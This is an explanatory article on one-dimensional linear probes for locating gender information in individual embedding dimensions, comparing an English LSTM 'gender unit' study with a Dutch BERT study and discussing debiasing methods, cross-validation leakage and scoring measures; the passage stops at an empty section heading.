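# Localising gender information to individual embedding dimensions with one-dimensional linear probes

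## Background: embeddings, probes and the question of where gender is encoded

A language model works on numbers, so it converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, which usually has several hundred entries or more. A simple classifier can recover a good deal about a word from its embedding alone, including the gender of words such as *mother* and *father*. One-dimensional linear probing tests where in the embedding that information is located. A researcher trains a separate classifier on each entry and compares the scores. The information is localised if a few entries contain nearly all of what a classifier can recover, and distributed if it is spread across many.

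### Embeddings, dimensions and directions

The older type of embedding is fixed, meaning that each word has one vector (an ordered list of numbers) that stays the same in every sentence. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used a well-known set of fixed embeddings, word2vec, which has 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and phrases from Google News. Training uses only information about which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. None of the 300 numbers is assigned a meaning in advance. A word's different uses also share the same vector. *Man*, as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, can refer to a male person or to people in general, and can also be an exclamation or a verb (*man the station*).

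BERT, a model Google released in 2018, computes a different vector for each occurrence of a word. It starts from a fixed vector for the word, or for pieces of the word if it is rare, and passes this through a series of layers (twelve in the base version), each of which mixes in information from the surrounding text. The result is a contextual embedding of 768 numbers. For example, Dutch *haar* means both "her" and "hair", and in a Dutch BERT model the vectors for the two meanings start out identical and diverge only in the deeper layers.

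Three invented numbers per word are enough to show what a dimension and a direction are.

| Word | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 1 minus dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| father | 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| queen | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| king | 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

A dimension is one numbered position, the same for every word. A direction is any weighted combination of dimensions. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, a word with numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ gets the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The last column uses the weights (1, −1, 0). A single dimension is the special case in which only one weight differs from zero.

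Dimension 3 in the table separates family words from royal ones but is useless for classifying gender. The values in dimension 1 are 1 for father, 3 for mother, 4 for king and 6 for queen, so a cut-off at 2 classifies three of the four words correctly, but no cut-off classifies all four. Dimension 2 does equally well. The direction in the last column classifies all four words correctly.

### Probes

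A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a finished model's embeddings to predict some property, without changing the model. They usually collect embeddings of words whose property is known, fit the classifier on some of the words and score it on the rest. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Probes were appealing because nobody could tell what the vectors contained by looking at them.

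A good score shows that the model encodes the information, meaning that it is present in readable form. This conclusion needs some care, because Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a fair amount from networks with random weights, and others in which a flexible probe memorised the labels of the words. The risk of memorisation is one reason many researchers use linear probes, which compute one weighted sum and compare it with a cut-off. A probe's score does not show whether the model also uses the information, that is, whether changing the information changes what the model does.

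A linear probe on all 768 dimensions tests whether gender is readable from the embedding, but it is a poor guide to which dimensions carry it, because the weights may be spread over all of them. In the toy table, the full probe is right in all four cases, while no single dimension is right in more than three. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, found the same gap in BERT. Ten directions or fewer were enough to read a word's part of speech almost as accurately as from the whole embedding, but the smallest sufficient set of individual dimensions they found contained more than half of the 768. A one-dimensional probe directly tests whether a given dimension carries gender. Its input is one number per word, so training can only set a cut-off value and choose which side counts as female.

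Two studies have examined this question in models during training. In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained an English LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and saved copies of it (checkpoints) as it trained. At each checkpoint, they measured how well a single dimension, their "gender unit", could account for the gender information in the model's fixed input embeddings.

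Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) extended the approach to contextual embeddings in *Is She Even Relevant?*, using a Dutch BERT model they trained from scratch on about 26 million words from 508 books. They fitted one linear classifier to all 768 dimensions and a separate one to each dimension, then compared how many of the female words and how many of the male words each classifier correctly identified.

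### What counts as gender

Lists of "gendered words" tend to mix several kinds of gender, which *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) distinguishes. Lexical gender belongs to the word itself. *Mother* is female and *son* is male even when they refer to no actual person, as in "every son loves his parents". Referential gender arises when someone refers to an actual person with wording that marks that person as female or male, such as *she*. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. It applies to nouns for things like tables and water as well as for people, and English is usually said to have none. Social gender includes stereotypes. Many people picture a woman when they hear that a cousin is a librarian, though neither noun is lexically female, and *nurse* has the same effect.

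Dutch makes the separation harder. Klein and colleagues place Dutch between German, which has a full system of grammatical gender, and English. The old contrast between masculine and feminine nouns is fading, especially in the Netherlands, but many professions still have two forms, such as *verpleger* and *verpleegster* for a nurse. The form without the feminine suffix was historically male and is now used for everyone, while the form with it refers only to women. The embedding of a Dutch profession word may therefore reflect its suffix, the person in the sentence and stereotypes about the job. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their gender direction mixes word form with stereotype.

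The probes in both studies learned to predict mostly what Cao and Daumé call lexical gender. Klein and colleagues describe their labels as grammatical gender, but the labelled words are pairs like *vader* and *moeder* ("father" and "mother") or *koning* and *koningin* ("king" and "queen"). The English list of van der Wal and colleagues, 82 pairs including *son* and *daughter*, is similar but adds pronouns such as *he* and *she*. Both groups use professions only afterwards, as test words. A dimension that scores well in the scan therefore separates *moeder* from *vader*, but it may not respond to a profession such as *plumber*.

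Both studies also use only two labels, female and male. Van der Wal and colleagues call this an "unfortunate simplification" and say that existing tools for measuring bias impose it. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reviews 304 papers on gender bias in language technology, most of which also treat gender as binary. These labels exclude people who are neither women nor men, singular *they*, newer pronouns such as *ze*, and expressions that don't specify gender. A two-label classifier also has to assign one of the labels to every embedding, so it would label *table* female or male just as it would *queen*.

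### One gender direction, or many

Researchers first looked for gender in embeddings as a direction in the vector space. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vector of *he* from that of *she*, *man* from *woman*, and so on for ten pairs. The ten differences were not parallel, as they would be if the words in each pair differed only in gender, partly because words like *man* have other uses. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than in random vectors, and they took it as the gender direction g.

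The dot product of a word's vector w and the gender direction g gives the word a gender score, w · g. The difference between the vectors for *she* and *he* was enough to place *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* at one end of a list of occupations and *maestro*, *skipper* and *philosopher* at the other. These scores correlated at 0.51 with the judgements of American crowdworkers about which jobs are stereotypically female or male. The remedy was to subtract the gender component from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, leaving w − (w · g)g, and rescale the result to its original length.

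Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the gender information survived this treatment. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) concluded that a few hand-picked directions could never be enough, and used classifiers to find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes from every vector the part that lies along the classifier's direction, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing. On GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-leaning from male-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions at right angles to one another.

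That experiment is odd because its labels came from a single direction. The researchers took the 7,500 words at either end of the line from *she* to *he* as female and male, so that one direction was enough to read the labels. The claim about dozens or hundreds of directions concerns how many INLP had to remove before nothing readable was left.

Two years later, the lead author of INLP revised the claim. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) searched directly for the direction whose removal most harms a linear classifier, and found that removing one was enough. In one experiment, a linear classifier predicted people's gender from BERT embeddings of their short online biographies with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction lowered this to 52.5%, slightly below the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender, while one round of INLP lowered it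 only to 99.0%. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) also needed to remove only one direction from the GloVe vectors, and found it with an even simpler method. They averaged the female and male vectors separately and removed the direction from one average to the other, which achieved in one step what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds.

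*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. With two labels, the means μ_F and μ_M differ by a single vector, μ_F − μ_M, so removing that one direction is enough to make the means equal.

The toy table shows how INLP can nevertheless need several rounds. The female mean there is (4.5, 2.5, 3.5) and the male mean is (2.5, 4.5, 3.5), so they differ by (2, −2, 0). Removing that direction turns *mother* and *father* both into (2, 2, 5), and *queen* and *king* both into (5, 5, 2), so no classifier can tell the two words in each pair apart. But a classifier could also have used the sum of dimensions 2 and 3, which is 6 for both female words and 8 for both male ones. Removing that direction instead gives (3, −2, 2) for *mother*, (1, −1, 1) for *father*, (6, 1, −1) for *queen* and (4, 2, −2) for *king*.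 Dimension 1 minus dimension 2 is now 5 for the female words and 2 for the male words, so the next probe is again perfect. The number of rounds therefore reflects how far each classifier's direction is from the difference of the means, not how many directions the model uses to store gender.

The one-direction result covers only linear classifiers. In Ravfogel and colleagues' 2022 GloVe experiment, non-linear classifiers still recovered gender with over 90% accuracy after the direction was removed.

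None of this shows how many dimensions are involved, because a single direction can put weight on all 768 of them. Researchers have approached that question separately, by studying individual units of a network. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues reported one unit in a recurrent network that tracked whether a product review was favourable, and two years later Anthony Bau and colleagues found that translation models rely on a small subset of their units. Van der Wal and colleagues cited work from 2020 and 2021 that traced gender to a small number of units, and they set out to learn how a model comes to encode gender this way.

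### Why the location matters

Anyone who wants to remove gender from an embedding needs to know how much other information will be lost with it. If one dimension carried all the gender information, setting that dimension to a constant would leave the other 767 intact. The biography experiment, in which Ravfogel and colleagues also predicted each person's profession, shows the effect of removing too much. Removing a hundred directions with INLP cut the accuracy of that prediction from 79.1% to 71.9%, while removing the single well-chosen direction lowered it only to 78.9%. Gender was equally unreadable in both cases.

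Measuring bias in a model's outputs is not enough to determine how much gender information its embeddings contain. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, tested four debiasing methods on BERT and the related model RoBERTa. They found that some methods made the outputs less biased while the gender information in the embeddings remained or even increased. This matters most when software uses the embeddings directly, for example to search CVs for candidates who fit a job.

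A single dimension is also convenient for researchers who want to explain a model. They can track it across checkpoints, list the words that score highest on it, or overwrite it and see how the model's behaviour changes. Only overwriting tests whether the model uses the dimension. Belinkov stresses that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a probe may pick up a property that the model does not use in its predictions.

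## Collecting the embeddings and fitting a classifier to each dimension

A scan of single dimensions starts from a table with one row per example and one column per dimension. At each checkpoint of their Dutch model, Klein and colleagues built such a table with 9,968 rows and 768 columns, and labelled every row female or male. A one-dimensional probe is trained to predict the labels from one column. The meaning of its score depends largely on decisions made before fitting, especially which words fill the rows.

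### From books to labelled vectors

Klein and colleagues trained a new model because they wanted full control over its training text and access to its checkpoints. The text is the books portion of SoNaR-500, a 500-million-word corpus of written Dutch. They used 80% of it for training and the rest for validation and testing, without splitting any book between sets, and did not balance how often women and men appear. They trained the model for 100 epochs (passes through the text). The loss on the validation books fell steeply until about epoch 20 and slowly after that, with no sign of overfitting.

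For the word list, the researchers translated and adapted the English pairs of van der Wal and colleagues, leaving out ambiguous forms such as *haar* and *zij* ("she" or "they"). The corpus has part-of-speech tags that could have separated some of the meanings, but the researchers did not rely on them, because even correctly sorted occurrences might vary in ways unrelated to gender. Leaving out ambiguous forms removed nearly all the pronouns, including *hij* ("he"), because its partner is *zij*. The only pronouns left are *hijzelf* and *zijzelf* ("himself" and "herself"). Some ambiguity remains, since *mr* is also the title of a Dutch law graduate of either sex.

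Klein and colleagues say in their description of the method that they used 60 pairs, but their table of counts lists 31 pairs, or 62 words. The table's rows add up to its stated totals, so it probably describes the real data, and 60 may be a rough count of words rather than pairs.

They took at most 200 occurrences of each word, to keep common words like *man* from far outnumbering rarer ones like *monnik* ("monk"). Forty of the 62 words reach this limit and supply 8,000 of the 9,968 examples. The least frequent words are *peetmoeder* ("godmother") with three occurrences, *stiefdochter* ("stepdaughter") and *ms* with six each, and *barones* with eight. The rarest words are mostly female, so there are slightly more male examples (5,170) than female ones (4,798). Always guessing "male" would be right 51.9% of the time.

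Each example is a vector from BERT's last layer. If BERT splits a word into pieces, the example is the average of the pieces' vectors. For instance, if it split *hertogin* ("duchess") into *hertog* and *in*, the vector for the feminine suffix *in* would make up half of the average.

The English data, by contrast, consist of at most 164 fixed vectors from the 82 pairs, and each word counts once, however common it is. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted their classifier on 80% of the words and tested it on the remaining 33 or so. Classifying one more or one fewer word correctly changes the test accuracy by about 3 percentage points, though they averaged over three separately trained models.

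### Keeping the occurrences of a word together

Klein and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation for the classifier with all 768 dimensions. They divided the examples into five parts (folds), fitted the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each fold had been the test set once. Shuffling the rows is the simplest way to form folds, but it would put some of the 200 occurrences of *moeder* in the training folds and others in the test fold. A classifier could then label the test occurrences correctly just by recognising *moeder*, without picking up anything that *moeder* has in common with *tante* ("aunt") or *koningin*.

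A word is easy to identify from its vector, even though the vector changes with context. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), a linear classifier trained on a single example of each word identified which word a BERT vector came from with about 90% accuracy.

How much this inflates a probe's score depends on the type of vector and the amount of training data. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) compared a part-of-speech probe's accuracy on words from its training data with its accuracy on similar words outside that data. For a linear probe on contextual vectors from a translation model, the gap was 3.3 percentage points after training on 50 sentences, and it disappeared with 30,000. On fixed vectors, the gap shrank from 24.1 points to 5.4.

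He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, ran a similar check on the vectors that the language model Pythia uses to score each possible next word. They probed these vectors for broad categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. The median accuracy was 0.874 when variants like *dog* and *Dog* could fall on both sides of the train-test split, and 0.841 when they had to stay together. One category dropped to 0.500, which is chance. Its 24 vocabulary entries came from only 14 words, so the probe had evidently learned the words rather than the category. The Dutch gender data, with 62 words, are closer to that case than to a large collection of sentences.

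The remedy is to put all occurrences of a word in the same fold. Researchers studying relations between words used a similar rule, the "lexical split", before BERT existed. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) also applied this split to the data for tuning a classifier's settings, because tuning on words from the training set favoured settings that helped the classifier memorise.

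Klein and colleagues used GroupKFold, a tool from the Python library scikit-learn, with each word as a group. According to scikit-learn's *GroupKFold*, every group is in the test set exactly once, and the folds have roughly equal numbers of examples. Each fold here has about 2,000 examples, from about a dozen words. The tool does not balance the classes, so one fold may have noticeably more male words than another. scikit-learn offers a variant, StratifiedGroupKFold, for cases where this imbalance matters.

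Grouping by word still allows related words to appear in both the training and test folds. Eighteen of the 62 words contain *vader*, *moeder*, *zoon* or *dochter*. If *moeder* is in the training folds and *schoonmoeder* ("mother-in-law") is in the test fold, and the model splits the longer word into *schoon* and *moeder*, the probe has already trained on one of the test word's two pieces. A stricter test would keep each such family of words in one fold. The overlap between *koning* and *koningin* can lower the probe's test score instead of raising it, because the two words share a stem but have opposite labels.

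Repeated words also reduce the effective size of the dataset. If all 9,968 examples were independent, the accuracy of pure guessing would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√9,968, or half a percentage point. If all occurrences of each word fell on the same side of the cut-off, there would be only 62 independent examples, and the standard deviation would be about 0.5/√62, or 6.4 points. The real figure is somewhere in between because occurrences of the same word differ.

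### How the choice of words decides what the probe measures

A high score shows that something separates the two word lists, but that may not be gender. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are all names of non-politicians, the probe cannot distinguish a unit that responds to politicians from one that responds to anything political. If they are random words, it cannot distinguish a politician unit from a unit for people in general, because few random words refer to people. The negative examples should therefore be as similar as possible to the positive ones in everything except the property being tested.

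The Dutch list is good by this standard. Nearly all of its words refer to people, so separating people from things does not help a dimension classify them. Rank and kinship also help little, because *koning* and *koningin* are both royal and *oom* and *tante* are both relatives. Only four of the 31 pairs add a feminine suffix to the male form (*koningin*, *prinses*, *barones* and *hertogin*), which limits how well a dimension could score by responding to suffixes.

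However, 14 of the pairs are family relations, counting godparents. A dimension that separates mothers, aunts and daughters from fathers, uncles and sons will score well even if it fails on the rest. The list also has no gender-neutral words, such as *tafel* ("table") or *persoon* ("person"). If female words are high on a dimension and male words are low, neutral words might be in the middle, or they might be low too, in which case the dimension only marks words as female. The probe's score would be the same either way.

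The surrounding sentence is another possible source of the signal. In ordinary prose, *moeder* often appears near *haar* and *vader* near *hij*, and these nearby words affect a contextual vector. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, dealt with this for other properties by generating pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect, such as verb tense. They did not test gender, but the same design would work if *vader* were replaced by *moeder* and the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

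Averaging over word pieces also loses detail. The average for *hertogin* does not show whether the gender information comes from the stem or the suffix. Gurnee and colleagues point out a similar problem: if researchers average a unit's activity over a whole French passage, they cannot tell whether the unit responds to French nouns or French verbs.

### A one-dimensional SVM is a cut-off

The probes of Klein and colleagues are linear support vector machines (SVMs). Let x be an example's value on the dimension, and let y be its label, +1 for male and −1 for female. The probe has two adjustable numbers, a weight w and an offset b. It computes the score wx + b and predicts "male" if the score is positive and "female" otherwise. Training picks the w and b that minimise

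w²/2 + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(wx + b)),

where the sum runs over all training examples. The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. The product y(wx + b) is positive when the example is on the correct side. An example costs nothing if the product is at least 1, and below that its cost grows in a straight line, so even a correct example incurs a small penalty if it is too close to the boundary. The term w²/2 favours small weights, and the constant C sets how much the penalties count against it.

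The cut-off is x = −b/w, where the score is zero. The probe labels values above it as male if w is positive, and values below it as male if w is negative. If w is zero, there is no cut-off, and every example gets the same label.

Take ten invented values, five female and five male, with C = 1. The solution is w = 0.5 and b = −2.5.

| Value x | Label | Score 0.5x − 2.5 | Penalty | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
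| 1 | female | −2.0 | 0 | correct |
| 2 | female | −1.5 | 0 | correct |
| 3 | female | −1.0 | 0 | correct |
| 3.5 | male | −0.75 | 1.75 | wrong |
| 4 | female | −0.5 | 0.5 | correct |
| 6 | male | 0.5 | 0.5 | correct |
| 6.5 | female | 0.75 | 1.75 | wrong |
| 7 | male | 1.0 | 0 | correct |
| 8 | male | 1.5 | 0 | correct |
| 9 | male | 2.0 | 0 | correct |

The cut-off is 2.5/0.5 = 5, and eight of the ten predictions are correct. The penalties add up to 4.5, and w²/2 adds 0.125, for a total of 4.625. With the same cut-off, a weight of 0.4 would give a total of 4.88, and a weight of 0.6 would give 4.78.

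No cut-off gets more than eight words right, and cut-offs at 3.25, 5 and 6.75 all get eight. At 3.25 both mistakes are on female words, and at 6.75 both are on male words. Training gives 5 because the hinge loss depends on how far each value is on the wrong side, while accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes.

The result also depends on the units. If we divide all ten values by ten and keep C at 1, the best weight becomes 1.7, and every cut-off from about 0.31 to 0.69 achieves the same minimum. That range is 3.1 to 6.9 on the original scale, so the software might return any of the three cut-offs just mentioned. This is an extreme case of a known weakness. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* warns that SVMs are "not scale invariant" and recommends standardising each column to mean 0 and variance 1. The effect should be much weaker with nearly 10,000 examples, because the sum of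 the penalties grows with the number of examples but w²/2 does not.

### Accuracy and separation

Under simple assumptions, the accuracy of a cut-off depends on a single number. Suppose that the female values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ_F and the male values one with mean μ_M, that both have standard deviation σ, and that there are equally many of each. The separation is the distance between the means in standard deviations:

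δ = |μ_M − μ_F| / σ.

The two curves cross halfway between the means, and that is the best place for the cut-off, since moving it would lose more examples of one class than it gained of the other. Each mean is then δ/2 standard deviations from the cut-off. An example is on the correct side unless it strays further than that towards the other class. The probability that it does not is Φ(δ/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This holds for both classes, so

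accuracy = Φ(δ/2).

| Separation δ | Accuracy of the best cut-off | Share of each class beyond the other class's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56.0% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.3% | 6.7% |
| 2.5 | 89.4% | 0.6% |

The formula works well for the ten values above, although they are far from normally distributed. The class means are 3.3 and 6.7, and the standard deviation within each class is about 2.1, so δ is about 1.6 and the predicted accuracy is 79%.

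The first row of the table shows why statistical significance is a poor guide here. With about 5,000 independent examples in each class, a separation of 0.3 would be some 15 times its standard error. The difference would clearly be real, yet a cut-off would still misclassify 44% of the words. If only 31 examples per class were independent, one per word, the same separation would be 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

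Real columns depart from the assumptions. Unequal class sizes move the best cut-off away from the midpoint, and the values in a class of 31 words may have several peaks instead of one. In the worst case, no single cut-off separates the classes. Suppose that on some dimension half of the female examples are family words with values near 1, the other half are titles with values near 9, and all male examples are near 5. The values determine gender completely, since only male words fall between 3 and 7. But a single cut-off can separate only one of the two female clusters from the male words, so its accuracy is at most 75%.

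The SVM reaches only 50% accuracy, although a cut-off with 75% accuracy exists. Both classes have a mean of 5, so any weight that lowers the penalties for one female cluster raises them at least as much for the other. The loss is therefore lowest at w = 0, where every example gets the same label. This is the one-dimensional version of the result in *LEACE* that a linear classifier cannot reduce its training loss by using the input when the class means are equal. The result applies to loss, not accuracy, which is why training can fail to find the better cut-off.

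### Other ways to score a dimension

Measures other than accuracy can also rank dimensions, and the main alternatives give quite different results for the ten values and the two-cluster case.

| Score | Ten values | Two female clusters |
|---|---|---|
| SVM accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Logistic regression accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Difference of means | 3.4 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.88 | 0.50 |
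| Mutual information | 0.28 bits (two bins, divided at 5) | 1 bit (three bins) |

The difference of means requires no fitting. Gurnee and colleagues used it to narrow down thousands of units inside a network's layers, rather than coordinates of an embedding, before fitting a classifier to the best ones. But a dimension with a large spread can have a large difference and still separate the classes badly. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation removes this problem and gives δ.

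Logistic regression also computes the score wx + b, so its cut-off is at −b/w, as with the SVM. Its penalty, log(1 + e^(−y(wx + b))), is never zero, so even examples far from the cut-off have some influence on it. In practice the two methods usually give similar results. Karwa and Singh first tried logistic regression on individual BERT dimensions and judged a linear boundary too simple for most of their properties. They then fitted logistic regression to many dimensions at once and discarded the least useful until 20 were left. This classifier is still linear, so any improvement must have come from combining dimensions, not from a more flexible boundary.

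The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the share of female–male pairs in which the male example has the higher value. For the ten values, the male example is higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses the AUC in the same way to test whether a direction in a language model separates successful attempts at a problem from failed ones. For two normal classes with equal spread, the AUC is Φ(δ/√2), which gives 0.58, 0.76, 0.86 and 0.96 for the four separations in the earlier table.

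The AUC has the advantage of using no cut-off, so it isn't affected by where training put one or by which class is larger. A score well below 0.5 is as informative as one well above it, and means that the female values are higher. In a study of protein models, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) therefore replaces the AUC with 1 − AUC for units whose values are mostly negative. For gender, it is simpler to take the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, although this raises the score of an uninformative dimension slightly above 0.5.

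Mutual information measures how much a value reveals about the label. With two classes of equal size, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit, and 1 bit means that the value determines gender. It is the only score in the table that detects the two-cluster pattern. Researchers usually compute it by sorting the values into bins. Karwa and Singh use ten bins with equal numbers of examples. Too many bins inflate the result. If each of the ten values had its own bin, the mutual information would be 1 bit however the labels were arranged.

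If both classes were normally distributed with equal spread in every dimension, δ, accuracy and AUC would rank the dimensions identically. In real models, the top dimension can depend on the score used. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked single units by information gain (another name for mutual information) and by how much the model's behaviour depended on them. In three of its models the two rankings disagreed on the top unit, even though one unit did nearly as well as the whole component it belonged to. Randomly chosen units in some of the models had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.75, above the 0.5 expected by chance. A candidate dimension's score should therefore be compared with those of ordinary dimensions as well as with chance.

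Accuracy is practical for the Dutch scan because the same measure applies to one dimension and to all 768, but the AUC would be safer for ranking single dimensions.

### Settings that the researchers do not report

Klein and colleagues do not give the value of C or say whether they standardised the columns. They also do not mention class weights, which penalise mistakes on the smaller class more heavily and so shift the cut-off. Their use of GroupKFold suggests that they worked with scikit-learn, where C is 1 by default, but the library has more than one linear SVM. According to scikit-learn, SVC uses the hinge loss given above, while LinearSVC squares the penalties and also pulls b towards zero. By comparison, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) reports the software, the value of C (0.005), how it was chosen, and the results of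 five folds repeated with three random seeds.

Klein and colleagues do not say whether the single-dimension scores come from held-out words, which is a more serious omission. They describe the grouped folds for the classifier that uses all dimensions, but for the single-dimension classifiers they write only that they trained a separate SVM on each dimension. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* calls testing a classifier on its own training data "a methodological mistake", because a classifier that just repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score.

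A probe with a single cut-off can't memorise 9,968 labels, and it would hardly overfit if that many examples were independent, but it can overfit to 62 words. If a dimension has no gender information, the occurrences of each word are close together on it, and every word counts equally, then the words are in random order. The most accurate cut-off for these 62 words will on average get about 60% of them right by luck, but its accuracy on new words would be 50%. An SVM does not choose the most accurate cut-off and real occurrences are more scattered, so the inflation in the Dutch scores is probably smaller. It would matter most for weak dimensions, where a score of 55% or 60% could be entirely due to the choice of words.

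## Comparing one dimension, all dimensions and all but one

The accuracy of a one-dimensional probe is hard to interpret without knowing how well a classifier does with the whole embedding. If a probe identifies gender correctly 77% of the time from one dimension, that dimension may contain most of the readable information or only a small part of it. Both studies therefore compared three classifiers: one using all dimensions, one using only the best dimension, and one using all the others. The full classifiers were about equally accurate for the English LSTM and the Dutch BERT, but the other two classifiers gave nearly opposite results in the two models.

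### What the three scores can show

The accuracy of the best dimension alone shows whether it is sufficient for classifying gender. The accuracy without it shows whether it is necessary.

| Best dimension alone | All but the best | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| close to the full score | well below the full score | One dimension contains most of the information. |
| close to the full score | close to the full score | One dimension is enough, but others duplicate it. |
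| well below the full score | close to the full score | The information is distributed, and the others can replace the best dimension. |
| well below the full score | well below the full score | The best dimension adds something unique, but a classifier also needs the others. |

The toy table of *mother*, *father*, *queen* and *king* fits the third row. Dimension 1 alone classifies three of the four words correctly, but removing it doesn't lower accuracy, because the sum of dimensions 2 and 3 still separates female from male words perfectly. Dimension 3 is useless alone but essential to that sum. So a dimension that scores low alone may still contribute to a larger probe.

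Some studies use "one-dimensional" for a direction rather than a single dimension. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, classified prompts as reasoning problems or factual questions using the internal vectors of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. One number per prompt was enough to classify 99.75% of them correctly, the same as with all 1,024 dimensions. That number was a weighted sum of all 1,024 dimensions, with weights taken from the difference between the class means, so the result does not show whether any single dimension would have been enough.

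### The English LSTM has a dominant gender unit

In the LSTM, the classifier using all dimensions reached about 85% accuracy on the test words by the end of the first epoch and settled at about 93% after three. The classifier using only the gender unit reached about 90% after about four epochs. Van der Wal and colleagues averaged these figures over three models trained from different random starting points.

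Early in training, the classifier without the gender unit was as accurate as the one using all dimensions. It slowly got worse during epoch 1, and in epoch 2 a classifier using only the gender unit overtook it. So the other dimensions became less useful for classifying gender as the unit became more useful. They kept some information, mostly about male words, while the unit mainly separated female words from the rest.

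The researchers divide this development into three phases. In the formation phase, the leading dimension keeps changing, and none of the early leading dimensions is the final gender unit. This phase lasts for about 30% of epoch 1, or about 27 million words, after which the final unit stays in the lead. In the consolidation phase, the model gradually rearranges its embeddings around that unit, and the unit takes more than another full epoch to separate the words as well as it can. The specialisation phase starts after about three epochs and strengthens the gender signal further, although accuracy has nearly levelled off by then.

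The boundaries between the phases are approximate. In *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis that includes an updated version of the study, Van der Wal (2026) acknowledges that the phases rest on qualitative judgement. The thesis ends the consolidation phase with epoch 1, leaving epochs 2 and 3 outside any phase.

### The Dutch BERT can do without its best dimension

The full classifier's accuracy for the Dutch model starts at about 50%, passes 68% by the end of epoch 2 and levels off just above 92% after epoch 20. These figures almost certainly come from held-out words, although Klein and colleagues write that they computed accuracy on the whole dataset, which could mean the words they used to fit the classifier. Even an untrained network gives different words different vectors, and a classifier with 768 weights could use those differences to learn the labels of 62 words. Its accuracy on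 the words used to fit it would therefore be far above 50% from the start.

Dimension 211 was the best single dimension, with an accuracy above 77% at epoch 100. Without it, the classifier still reached more than 92%. The next best dimensions were 270, 586, 721 and 604. The researchers plot these dimensions' accuracies over training and describe them as relatively high, with none dominating.

Five good dimensions are not enough to show that gender is widely distributed. They could be near-copies of a single signal, or they could be independent of one another, in which case a classifier might need few others. For instance, if dimension 211 predicted gender correctly 77% of the time, the other four each did so 70% of the time, and all five were independent, their best weighted sum would be correct about 90% of the time. Fitting a classifier to the five together, or removing all five at once,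 would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Klein and colleagues do not report either test.

They conclude that BERT "does not rely on a single 'gender unit'", but the comparison shows only that a classifier does not need one. They also see the Dutch result as support for the claim that gender occupies many directions (Ravfogel et al., 2020). The result is evidence that gender information is spread over many dimensions, but not that it occupies many directions, because the full classifier computes a single weighted sum and so reaches its 92% accuracy using one direction.

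Klein and colleagues also note that their BERT model took longer to reach its best accuracy, about 20 epochs against three for the LSTM, and describe its encoding of gender as more gradual. Counting words instead of epochs gives a similar gap. The Dutch training books contain about 21 million words, but the researchers cut them into sequences of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), each overlapping the previous one by 384. Most passages therefore appeared about four times per epoch, and 20 epochs come to roughly 1.7 billion words, against 270 million for three LSTM epochs. The two totals are not fully comparable, because BERT learns by filling in masked words and only some of the words in each pass are training targets. It's hard to say how much of the gap has to do with gender.

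The loss on the validation books also dropped suddenly between epochs 16 and 20, just before gender accuracy levelled off. The model was evidently getting better at Dutch in general then, so the plateau may not mark a stage specific to gender. Klein and colleagues also do not report when dimension 211 first became the most predictive of gender, so its timing cannot be compared with the point at which the LSTM's gender unit became established.

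### What removing a dimension should cost

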